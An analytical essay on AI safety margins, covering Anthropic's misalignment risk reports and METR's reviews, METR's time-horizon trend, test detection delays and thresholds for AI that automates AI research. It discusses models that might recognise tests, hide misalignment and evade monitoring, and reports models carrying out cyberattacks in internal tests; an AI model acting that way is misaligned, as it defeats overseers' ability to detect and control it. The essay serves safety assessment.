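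Anthropic admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it introduced in April 2026. It did not consider them a significant safety risk "for a model at this capability level", but said that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. It rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models. In effect, the gap between the model's capabilities and the danger threshold was compensating for these errors.

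The August 2026 report makes a more elaborate argument and focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor that Anthropic calls Model 2. Anthropic divides the case on misalignment into eight claims. The first, that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", depends most directly on the models' limited ability.

Several other claims concern what the models are inclined to do. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that they have a severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It supports this with its experience of earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, its analysis of how it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. From each of these alone, it concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it reaches "very unlikely" by combining them. That is reasonable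 if the four lines of evidence are mostly independent. But if models behave well because they recognise tests, both the new test results and the good record of earlier models could be misleading for the same reason.

Anthropic also argues that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It considers them likely to work against a misalignment it already knows about, or an undiscovered one that appears only in certain situations, but only "somewhat likely" to work against a hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does. These claims also depend on the model's ability, because monitoring stops only a model that cannot evade it. Of the main parts of the argument, only the claims about the models' inclinations could still hold after a large increase in ability, and even those rely on tests that a more capable model may find easier to recognise.

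Anthropic lists four main limitations of its case. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities, and recognise tests more often, than it believes. Some misalignment that appears only in certain situations might be more harmful and harder to find than expected. Relevant abilities and inclinations might also change suddenly as models grow. Such a change would be a cliff in the weapons laboratories' sense, and a wide margin measured on one model would be weak evidence about the next.

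In August, Anthropic raised its overall estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The ability tests did not prompt the change. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. These incidents are useful evidence because they show how models behaved when an action had real consequences, but they are a poor substitute for advance warning.

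Withholding a model from the public removes only part of the risk. Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, but its staff use it heavily to write software and to produce training data for other models. Anthropic describes it as a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, though a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been. A model used this way has access to the systems and code used to build its successors, so the safety margin for misalignment has to be adequate before staff start using it.

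Zvi Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he describes some of the new information as alarming and credits Anthropic with disclosing more than it had to. The reports were also detailed enough for others to judge which parts of the argument mattered most.

### METR's review

In October, METR published its assessment of the misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). As their best guess, the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods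 would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its review of their text. The reviewers did no tests of their own for this assessment, so their agreement that the models' abilities were limited is not an independent measurement of those abilities. Their criticisms are more informative, because an argument can be inadequate even if every fact in it is correct.

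An example with invented numbers shows why the disagreement matters. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model has undetected dangerous aims, and that a model with such aims would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe because its abilities are limited. The overall risk is 1 in 10,000. If a more capable successor with such aims would have a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk rises to 1 in 100. To bring it back to 1 in 10,000 without better safeguards, the developer would have to reduce the chance of hidden dangerous aims to 1 in 1,000. It would also need evidence that it had done so, and METR found the existing evidence weakest on this point.

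Better safeguards could make up some of the difference. Clymer and colleagues think control arguments can remain useful for considerably more capable systems than inability arguments can. A red team has information about countermeasures that the model lacks, can try one attack after another, and can use AI to help. But as systems produce work that people cannot reliably check, a red team may be unable to show that it has anticipated the ways those systems could evade control.

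Greater capability also affects several parts of the argument at once. A more capable model can do more harm, and it may be better at avoiding monitors and recognising tests. Root-sum-square assumes that uncertainties are independent, so it would be the wrong way to combine these. Simple addition would be safer, but Anthropic states the strength of its claims in words such as "unlikely", not in numbers that could be added.

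The margin is already in doubt for another danger in the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

After inability and control, Clymer and colleagues describe trustworthiness arguments, which aim to show that a system able to cause a catastrophe would reliably avoid causing one. In 2024 they expected that a conservative trustworthiness argument for advanced systems would require fundamental research advances. Until developers have those advances, a capable model that is safe only because it behaves well will be much harder to vouch for than a model too weak to do serious harm.

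## METR's time horizons and growth between assessments

A developer that relies on its models being too weak to cause serious harm needs to know how long they will stay that weak. METR publishes a widely used measure of how fast models are improving, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

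### Timing people, then models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes just under an hour, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

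METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks against the clock, and its own staff timed the shortest ones. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from distorting it. Where nobody had succeeded, researchers estimated the length. Each model then attempted each task about eight times. METR marked every attempt as a pass or a fail and fitted a curve to the results:

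chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half, so h is the model's time horizon.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a horizon of 59 minutes, but it would succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 1, and on that curve a model still succeeds at one in seven tasks six times as long as its horizon. This matters for safety because an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked can retry, and so does not need a 50 percent success rate. But retrying helps less than the curve suggests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time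 at another third.

### Shorter doubling times and wider intervals

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95 percent interval of 171 to 249 days. In January, METR (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. The doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161, and 89 days for those released since 2024.

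Part of this apparent acceleration came from the new tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time for the period since 2023 was 165 days. Changing the tasks cut the measured horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the doubling time was about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, which is between the two January figures. They also found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This result can't be compared with METR's February measurement of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, because the two used different sets of tasks. Comparing them anyway would give a misleading doubling time of nearly eight months.

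METR thinks time horizons are getting harder to measure. It had begun to run out of tasks that the best models could fail, and the longest tasks are the least well measured. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set and had estimated how long the others take. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

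Because there are so few long tasks, small changes to the analysis have large effects on the estimated horizon. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that leaving out the tasks it had made public cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Crediting the model with a success on every task under 15 minutes also lowered its horizon, from 12 hours to 9. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, which had flattened the fitted curve. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length. *How to game the METR plot* describes a similar oddity in METR's first results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60 percent of the tasks lasting one to two hours, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours.

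Comparison with people is also becoming a less useful way to measure models. Kinniment and colleagues report that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Models and people still differ on work that requires judgement, but a computer cannot mark that work. In one new task, METR's researchers scored AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

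The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. If the tasks are unusually easy, every model's horizon rises together and the slope of the trend barely changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which might affect the trend, but the reanalysis could not test for this bias.

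### How long a margin lasts

If the horizon doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d). It is therefore convenient to measure a margin in doublings:

k = log₂(threshold / current horizon)

A margin of k doublings lasts k × d months.

| Time between assessments | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2x | 1.1x |
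| 3 months | 1.8x | 1.3x |
| 6 months | 3.2x | 1.8x |
| 12 months | 10.1x | 3.3x |

A developer that chose to test every six months when time horizons doubled every seven months was accepting 1.8x growth between tests. To keep growth to the same factor at the present rate, it would have to test about every three months. These factors apply only to time horizons and do not convert into effective compute, so they cannot be used to check an interval like Anthropic's 4x.

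Capabilities also grow during an assessment. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and the time horizon of the best models grows by about 9 percent in two weeks. It would grow by more than 200 percent during a six-month laboratory trial.

### A QMU calculation with an invented threshold

Suppose that some severe harm becomes possible at a horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. This number is invented, and nobody has shown that any danger begins there. With the best public models at 27 hours, the margin is:

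M = log₂(160/27) = 2.57 doublings

It would last 9.2 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months, and 18 months at seven.

METR's March analysis estimated that the choice of tasks often introduces uncertainty of a factor of two in both directions, so one doubling is a fair allowance for the measurement. Suppose experts could defend any threshold from 40 to 640 hours, which is two doublings either way. Simple addition gives U = 3 and a confidence ratio of 2.57/3 = 0.86, so the margin fails. Root-sum-square gives U = √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 and a ratio of 1.15, so the margin passes.

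However, the two errors might not be independent, which would rule out root-sum-square. Suppose a developer sets its threshold by watching what earlier models could do at known horizons. If its testers elicited those models' dangerous abilities poorly, the threshold will be too high. If they use the same weak methods on the new model, its horizon will look too short. Both mistakes make the margin look wider than it is, so simply adding the errors is safer.

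| Uncertainty in the horizon (doublings) | Uncertainty in the threshold (doublings) | M/U by addition | M/U by root-sum-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.86 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.71 | 2.30 |

Halving the error in the horizon is just enough for the margin to pass by both conventions. Reducing the uncertainty in the threshold to half a doubling, which puts the threshold between about 113 and 226 hours, raises the ratio much further, but the ratio would still be below the 3 that the weapons laboratories associate with high confidence. If the uncertainties are added, reaching 3 would require a margin of 4.5 doublings, and so a horizon of no more than about 7 hours.

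AI models have an equivalent of Sandia's alarm age, the point at which an ageing part's ratio falls to 1. With the better-known threshold and simple addition, U is 1.5 doublings. The margin shrinks to 1.5 doublings after models grow by another 1.07 doublings, which takes 3.8 months at the present rate. The best estimate is that models will reach the threshold in 9.2 months, but after 3.8 months the developer can no longer be confident that the model is below it. A developer that tests every six months would find this out about two months late.

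### How late a test detects a crossing

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of tests that sometimes miss what they are looking for. They rank tests on a scale by the severity of the danger each can detect, and assign each part of the scale a detection rate, r, which measures how sensitive the tests there are. The evaluator's estimate is the most severe danger that any test has detected. In the model it may therefore be too low but never too high. If the threshold is at y* and an AI system has reached a higher level y, and r is constant between them, the chance that every test has missed the crossing is:

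exp(−r × (y − y*))

The illustration uses a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5, and AI systems advance by one unit at each step. Sensitive tests detect the crossing half a step late on average. Tests a quarter as sensitive detect it 1.5 steps late, and just under 10 percent of the time they never detect it.

Bova and colleagues then suppose that evaluators lack the resources to build good tests for anything above level 6. The sensitive tests now miss the crossing about 10 percent of the time and the weaker ones 40 percent. If the threshold is above level 6, the chance of missing it exceeds 80 percent with either set. Concentrating all the good tests above level 6 doesn't solve this, because a crossing at level 5 then goes unnoticed for about a step longer, and evaluators have little idea beforehand how close the crossing is. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests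 near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers.

All these numbers are illustrative, and a unit of danger has no fixed meaning. If one unit were one doubling of the time horizon, a delay of 1.5 units would last 5.4 months at the current growth rate. By then the best models' time horizon would be 2.8 times the threshold.

More frequent testing is only a partial remedy. In this model, evaluators who repeat the same tests learn nothing new about dangers they have already tested for. They learn only from the harder tests that a stronger system can now pass. A separate, simpler calculation assumes that each round of tests has an independent chance of detecting a threshold crossing. A perfect test every six months detects a crossing three months late on average. If the test has only a 50 percent chance of detecting it each time, the average delay is nine months, long enough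 for the horizon to grow almost sixfold. Running that weaker test every three months cuts the delay to 4.5 months, which is still longer than the delay with a perfect test every six months.

Bova and colleagues warn that even when a test gives an early warning, people working to a deadline may dismiss it as a false positive and put their effort into justifying the dismissal. A developer can guard against this by deciding before the test what result would count as a false positive.

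### Sudden jumps and unreleased models

The growth formula describes a smooth curve, but actual growth comes in jumps as each new model is released. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its measured horizon was 12 hours, compared with a little over 5 for Opus 4.5. That is 1.2 doublings, while the 3.6-month trend would predict 0.7. The intervals for the two models overlap, so noise may explain part of the jump. But if a developer had left room only for average growth, its margin would have been half a doubling too small.

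METR cautions that its public list of time horizons is not a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited staff and skips some releases. In mid-2026 the list still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

A more serious limitation is that METR's trend describes public models, while developers have stronger unreleased ones, such as Anthropic's Model 2. If the best unreleased model is three months ahead of the trend, its horizon is about 48 hours. The margin in the invented example then falls from 2.57 doublings to 1.73, which would be used up in about six months. With a six-month lead, the margin is 0.9 doublings and would be used up in just over three months. For misalignment, the relevant margin is the unreleased model's.

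### How well forecasts have held up

A margin that has to last until the next assessment depends on a forecast of capability growth. In an early forecast, Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and expected models to reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. The horizon was 27 hours in November 2026. At the present rate, it would reach 167 hours in about September 2027, and even if growth slowed to the original doubling time of seven months, it would do so by mid-2028. A forecast made in March 2025 from the seven-month trend would have put the November 2026 horizon at about 7 hours. That is nearly two doublings too low, though the exact error is uncertain because the tasks changed.

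Some people who expected faster growth were also wrong. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled seeing fairly compelling arguments that models might reach about 8 hours by that August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. He estimated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than before but without any very large jumps. In the discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a commenter compared GPT-5 with the curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The curve showed models handling four-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon at that reliability was 25 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6's was still little more than an hour in February 2026.

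In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared within weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. METR's November measurement of 27 hours is much closer to her original forecast. Her revised guess may therefore be too high, but the November tasks were new and harder, so the result does not settle which forecast was better. Her revision does show how much one noisy measurement can change an expert's forecast.

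These misses were mostly between one and three doublings, as large as the uncertainties in the QMU example. Forecasts over shorter periods are less uncertain. If the true doubling time is between 2.9 and 4.3 months, the range of METR's January estimates, time horizons will grow by a factor of 2.6 to 4.2 in six months, but by a factor of 25 to more than 100 in 20 months. Past trends may also underestimate growth if AI speeds up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR put recent progress at Anthropic at about twice its earlier rate.

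### Is a software scale the right one?

One objection to using time horizons as a scale for danger is that completing a long programming task does not in itself harm anyone. A biological attack, for instance, requires materials and laboratory skill that METR's tasks do not measure.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as degrees of temperature do, so no one can say whether ability itself is growing exponentially. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found evidence of uneven units in METR's data. For AI models, difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A margin of 2.57 doublings may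 represent a lot of progress or very little, depending on where it lies on the scale.

Cotra suggests that the time-horizon scale may break down altogether at the upper end. People usually divide a project lasting months into smaller pieces, so a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size in the same way. She thinks this probably won't fully work, but might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. If so, the last doubling before 160 hours could matter far more than earlier ones, and a small increase in time horizon near a threshold at that point could bring a large increase in what a model can do.

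Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He estimates that the trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours in September at 80 percent reliability. On the companies' own research work, the equivalent was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The difference is about seven doublings, which would be far larger than any other uncertainty in the QMU example. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

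Part of this difference comes from what the tasks demand. METR's tasks are self-contained, and it compares models with people who are new to the work. On problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A model that matches the contractors may still be far behind the staff. For some dangers the contractor is the better comparison, since someone breaking into an unfamiliar company's network also lacks an employee's background knowledge. Naam's METR figures are also extrapolations from a general index of benchmark scores, not measured horizons.

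The stronger defence of time horizons is that their growth rate carries over to other work better than their level does. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, at very different absolute lengths. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with unclear goals or limited resources, but improved on them about as fast. However, Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models most easily. The 3.6-month figure may therefore overstate growth in other abilities, but when deciding how often to test, overestimating growth is safer than underestimating it.

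A developer could connect the time-horizon scale to a particular danger by giving its own tests to a series of models whose horizons are known. In cybersecurity, it could record the horizon at which models first solve single steps of an attack, then several steps in sequence. This would reduce the uncertainty in the threshold for attacks, which is the reduction that helps most in the QMU example. The method would work only for stages that some model has already reached, so the developer would still have to extrapolate to a complete attack. In biology, the same exercise would connect programming ability to scores on written questions, but the developer would still not know how much those scores matter in a laboratory.

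## The threshold for AI that automates AI research

A capability threshold should be easier to locate in AI research than in most fields. Much of the work is programming, where METR's tasks are most informative, and developers can watch their own staff use the models instead of guessing what an attacker might do. This threshold also affects the others. Anthropic warns that automated AI research could improve models so quickly that every other danger in its policy would soon follow. Developers would then use up their margins for biological weapons and cyberattacks much faster than planned.

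### What counts as automating research

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all define the threshold in two ways, by whether models could replace researchers and by whether AI progress has sped up. The OpenAI definitions below are for the "Critical" level in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework.

| Company | Replacing researchers | Speeding up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further |
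| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A model could do all the work of "any team" at Google that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A research agent outperforms human scientists | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

OpenAI also has a lower level, "High", for a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would.

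A developer can in principle test whether a model could replace human researchers before it does, but the result depends on more than the model's ability. If computing became cheaper, a model could cross Anthropic's threshold without improving. Google DeepMind's "any team" could mean every team or just one, and a single team would be much easier to replace.

The speed of AI progress is closer to what people fear, but an acceleration can be measured only after it has begun. Google DeepMind's definition applies only after a model "has been used" to accelerate progress. Anthropic also counts acceleration that it expects but has not yet seen, which gives earlier warning if its forecasts are accurate.

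"Double the rate of progress" is also a higher bar than it sounds. Anthropic means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve 3x in a normal year, for a combined 9x, so doubling the rate would mean an 81x improvement in one year. If computing power still grew only 3x, algorithms, the part that researchers control most directly, would have to improve 27x, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

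### Anthropic's changing definition

Anthropic has had a threshold for AI research since October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, with one level for models that could do an entry-level researcher's job and another for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The February 2026 rewrite replaced both with a single test of whether a model could compress two years of the progress made between 2018 and 2024 into one year.

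In April, Anthropic added the replacement test and changed the speed comparison. Progress now had to be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI. This isolates the effect of AI better, but staff have to estimate how fast they would have moved without tools they use every day.

Anthropic changed the comparison again in July. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate observed over at least three generations of models developed without significant help from AI. Further acceleration must seem likely, whereas in April it only had to be possible.

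Suppose progress before AI tools peaked at 9x a year. Good ideas have since become harder to find, so people working without AI would now manage only 3x, but with AI they still reach 9x. Under the April definition, AI has crossed the threshold, because 9x is two years of progress at 3x. Under the July definition, progress would have to reach 81x a year, which is two years of progress at the earlier peak of 9x.

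Anthropic considered this kind of case and argued that if AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, the trend may well continue without accelerating, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement. That is a reasonable account of the danger, but a threshold meant as a warning should probably still trigger in this example, because AI already contributes half of all progress and the pace could jump if the slowdown were temporary (a chip shortage, say) and then ended.

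The July definition took effect on the 8th, a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report. A model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable", and if a risk report on such a model is heavily redacted, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review. For a model below the threshold, Anthropic must obtain a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, asks for one. Anthropic has also promised to delay development in two situations, both of which concern highly capable models. A narrower definition therefore postpones both the automatic review and any promised delay. The company acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

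### How much of the research AI does

The simplest measurement is the share of code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. An 80 percent share does not make research five times faster, because programming is only part of the work. If programming takes 40 percent of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the other 60 percent remains, and the project finishes about 1.7 times as fast.

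Anthropic has since tried to measure research as a whole. It estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, compared with under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

The rise is too large to dismiss as noise, but the level depends on what the raters count as "leading". A model may also be a poor judge of who supplied the important idea, particularly when it is reviewing a similar model's work. Claude's share can also grow without people finishing any sooner, if Claude runs many small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. Even if the 26 percent took no human time, the remaining 74 percent would limit the speed-up to 1.35x, not counting any help Claude gives with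 the rest.

The share of work that Claude leads could still grow quickly. It rose from about 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, a roughly 35-fold increase in the odds that Claude led a given piece of work. Another increase of that size in the odds would bring the share to 92 percent by February 2027. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the remaining work may be harder to hand over. Still, once Claude leads 26 percent of the work, there might be little time before it leads most of it.

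Mowshowitz describes CoBench, a more direct test from the August risk report. Anthropic gives a model problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved and records how often the model finds the root cause. The company left out problems that Claude Mythos Preview solved reliably, and it considers 85 percent the score of a model that could fully replace its research staff. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent and Model 2 scored 62.8 percent.

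Here, unusually, a developer has published a measured value and a limit on the same scale, and the margin is 22 points. But finding the cause of a known problem is only part of research, which also involves deciding which problems are worth solving. The public account gives no uncertainty for the 85 percent, which must be a guess because no model has yet replaced the staff. Model 2 also looks different on a second scale, an index that combines many benchmarks, where it is only 1.5 points ahead. Mowshowitz equates that lead to about a month of progress, but he suspects that the index understates the ability of a model built for internal research.

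Anthropic reports that Claude has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's clearest tests no longer show improvements because models already score near the top. The benchmark index had kept rising, with the Mythos models several months ahead of the trend, but Anthropic believed AI assistance had not caused that jump. Mowshowitz finds this hard to reconcile with how fast things seem to be moving.

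### From faster staff to faster progress

This threshold is hard to set partly because nobody knows how much faster AI progress becomes when researchers work faster. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and one who can think of ten times as many experiments may have to wait for the same limited supply of chips.

Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the roughly 4x it had observed from Mythos, or about 40x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It offers a guess that progress would double if everyone worked 5 times as fast, and interprets another forecasting group's model as implying about 8 times.

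A simple formula shows how much depends on the disagreement. Suppose that overall progress is

speed of progress = (speed of staff)^a

where a is smaller when computing power is the main constraint. Each estimate of what it takes to double progress fixes a value of a, which then gives the effect of a 4x gain.

| Estimate | Staff speed needed to double progress | a | Progress when staff are 4x as fast |
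|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5x | 0.43 | 1.8x |
| The other group's model | 8x | 0.33 | 1.6x |
| Anthropic | 40x | 0.19 | 1.3x |

The same measurement puts Anthropic either just short of its threshold or far below it, depending on the value of a. Better staff surveys would not resolve the disagreement over a, but an experiment might. Anthropic could give some teams much more AI help than others, hold their computing power fixed, and compare their progress.

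The 4x figure is doubtful, since people judge their own productivity badly. METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey when it reviewed the February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger of a large acceleration before full automation. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

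In November, METR questioned whether Anthropic's July models were still below the threshold. The models had been in use inside the company for months, but neither METR nor Anthropic could point to a measurement that settled the question.

### Why the danger threshold is harder still

The written threshold is meant to be reached before the danger. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, Anthropic treats a doubled rate of progress as a potential early warning. It is most worried about a runaway process in which AI improves AI and effective compute grows by a factor of 10³ to 10¹⁰ in a year.

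How early the warning comes depends on the normal rate. In Anthropic's example of 9x a year, a doubled rate gives 9², or 81x, about a twelfth of the bottom of that range. But Anthropic's estimate for 2018 to early 2024 was 35x a year, and doubling that gives 35², or about 1,200x. That is already inside the range, so on those figures there is no margin between the warning and the danger.

The danger threshold also depends on circumstances outside the model. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflow, so the same model could be harmless in a small laboratory and dangerous in one with a hundred times the computing power. Security matters too, because a thief with enough chips could use a stolen model to build stronger ones. Governments also need time to respond, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports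 Anthropic's observation that no intelligence can make elections come sooner. If laws and institutions keep changing at their present speed, the threshold is partly the point at which AI outpaces them, which will differ from country to country.

Developers must also choose a baseline for measuring a model's risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes a fixed baseline, set at one date, from a marginal one, which counts only the risk a model adds to what is already available. A fixed baseline can hold back a careful company while others go ahead. With a marginal baseline, a competitor's release can suddenly move the threshold, and total risk can keep rising even though each release adds little to the one before, a problem called "risk creep".

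Laboratories also cannot find the threshold by testing to failure, because setting off runaway progress would cause the event they want to avoid. They can run smaller experiments, such as letting models carry out a short research project by themselves, but a process that compounds may look ordinary over a few weeks. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that extreme scenarios may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. It adds that outsiders rely almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

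Crossing this threshold may also change the growth rate that every assessment schedule depends on. With METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow 1.8x in three months. If automated research halves the doubling time to 1.8 months, they grow 3.2x in three months, an increase that previously took six. A developer would then have to test every six weeks to keep growth between tests at 1.8x.

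The acceleration could be worse than a single halving. If each doubling took 20 percent less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months, ten doublings would take 16 months instead of 36. The tenth would take about two weeks, roughly as long as METR needs to evaluate one model. Shortages of chips or electricity would probably slow progress eventually, but a developer can't count on that happening before models become dangerous.

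### The chance that the next step crosses it

When a threshold is this uncertain, a developer might try to state the chance that the next model crosses it. Suppose the danger lies somewhere between the present level of effective compute and 1,000 times that level, and is equally likely to be at any point on a logarithmic scale. The interval from 1x to 4x is then as likely to contain it as the interval from 100x to 400x. The chance that one 4x step crosses the threshold is

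P = ln 4 / ln 1,000 = 0.20

If nothing happens, the range that remains is shorter, and the next step covers more of it:

P = ln 4 / (ln 1,000 − ln 4) = 0.25

| 4x step, if no earlier step crossed | Range of 1,000x | Range of 1,000,000x |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Third | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Fourth | 0.50 | 0.14 |

In the first case, a fifth 4x step would certainly cross the threshold, because 4⁵ is 1,024, which is more than 1,000. At 35x a year, a 4x step takes less than five months and the whole 1,000x range takes just under two years.

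Extending the range to a million halves the first figure, from 20 percent to 10 percent, and no test has shown which range is right. The logarithmic scale is also an assumption. If the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere on a linear scale from 1 to 1,000, the first step would have a 0.3 percent chance of crossing it, because nearly all of that range lies far beyond that step. A developer could therefore report any of these three figures without having learned anything about its model.

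The weapons laboratories' ratio of margin to uncertainty (M/U) is no more informative. On the logarithmic scale, the best estimate of the threshold is the middle of the range, about 5 doublings above the present level. The threshold could be 5 doublings lower than that, so M/U is 1. For the range of a million, the margin and the uncertainty are both 10 doublings, so the ratio is still 1. It is 1 for any range that begins at the present level, so it reflects only the possibility that danger might begin immediately. Any error in measuring the model lowers the ratio below 1.

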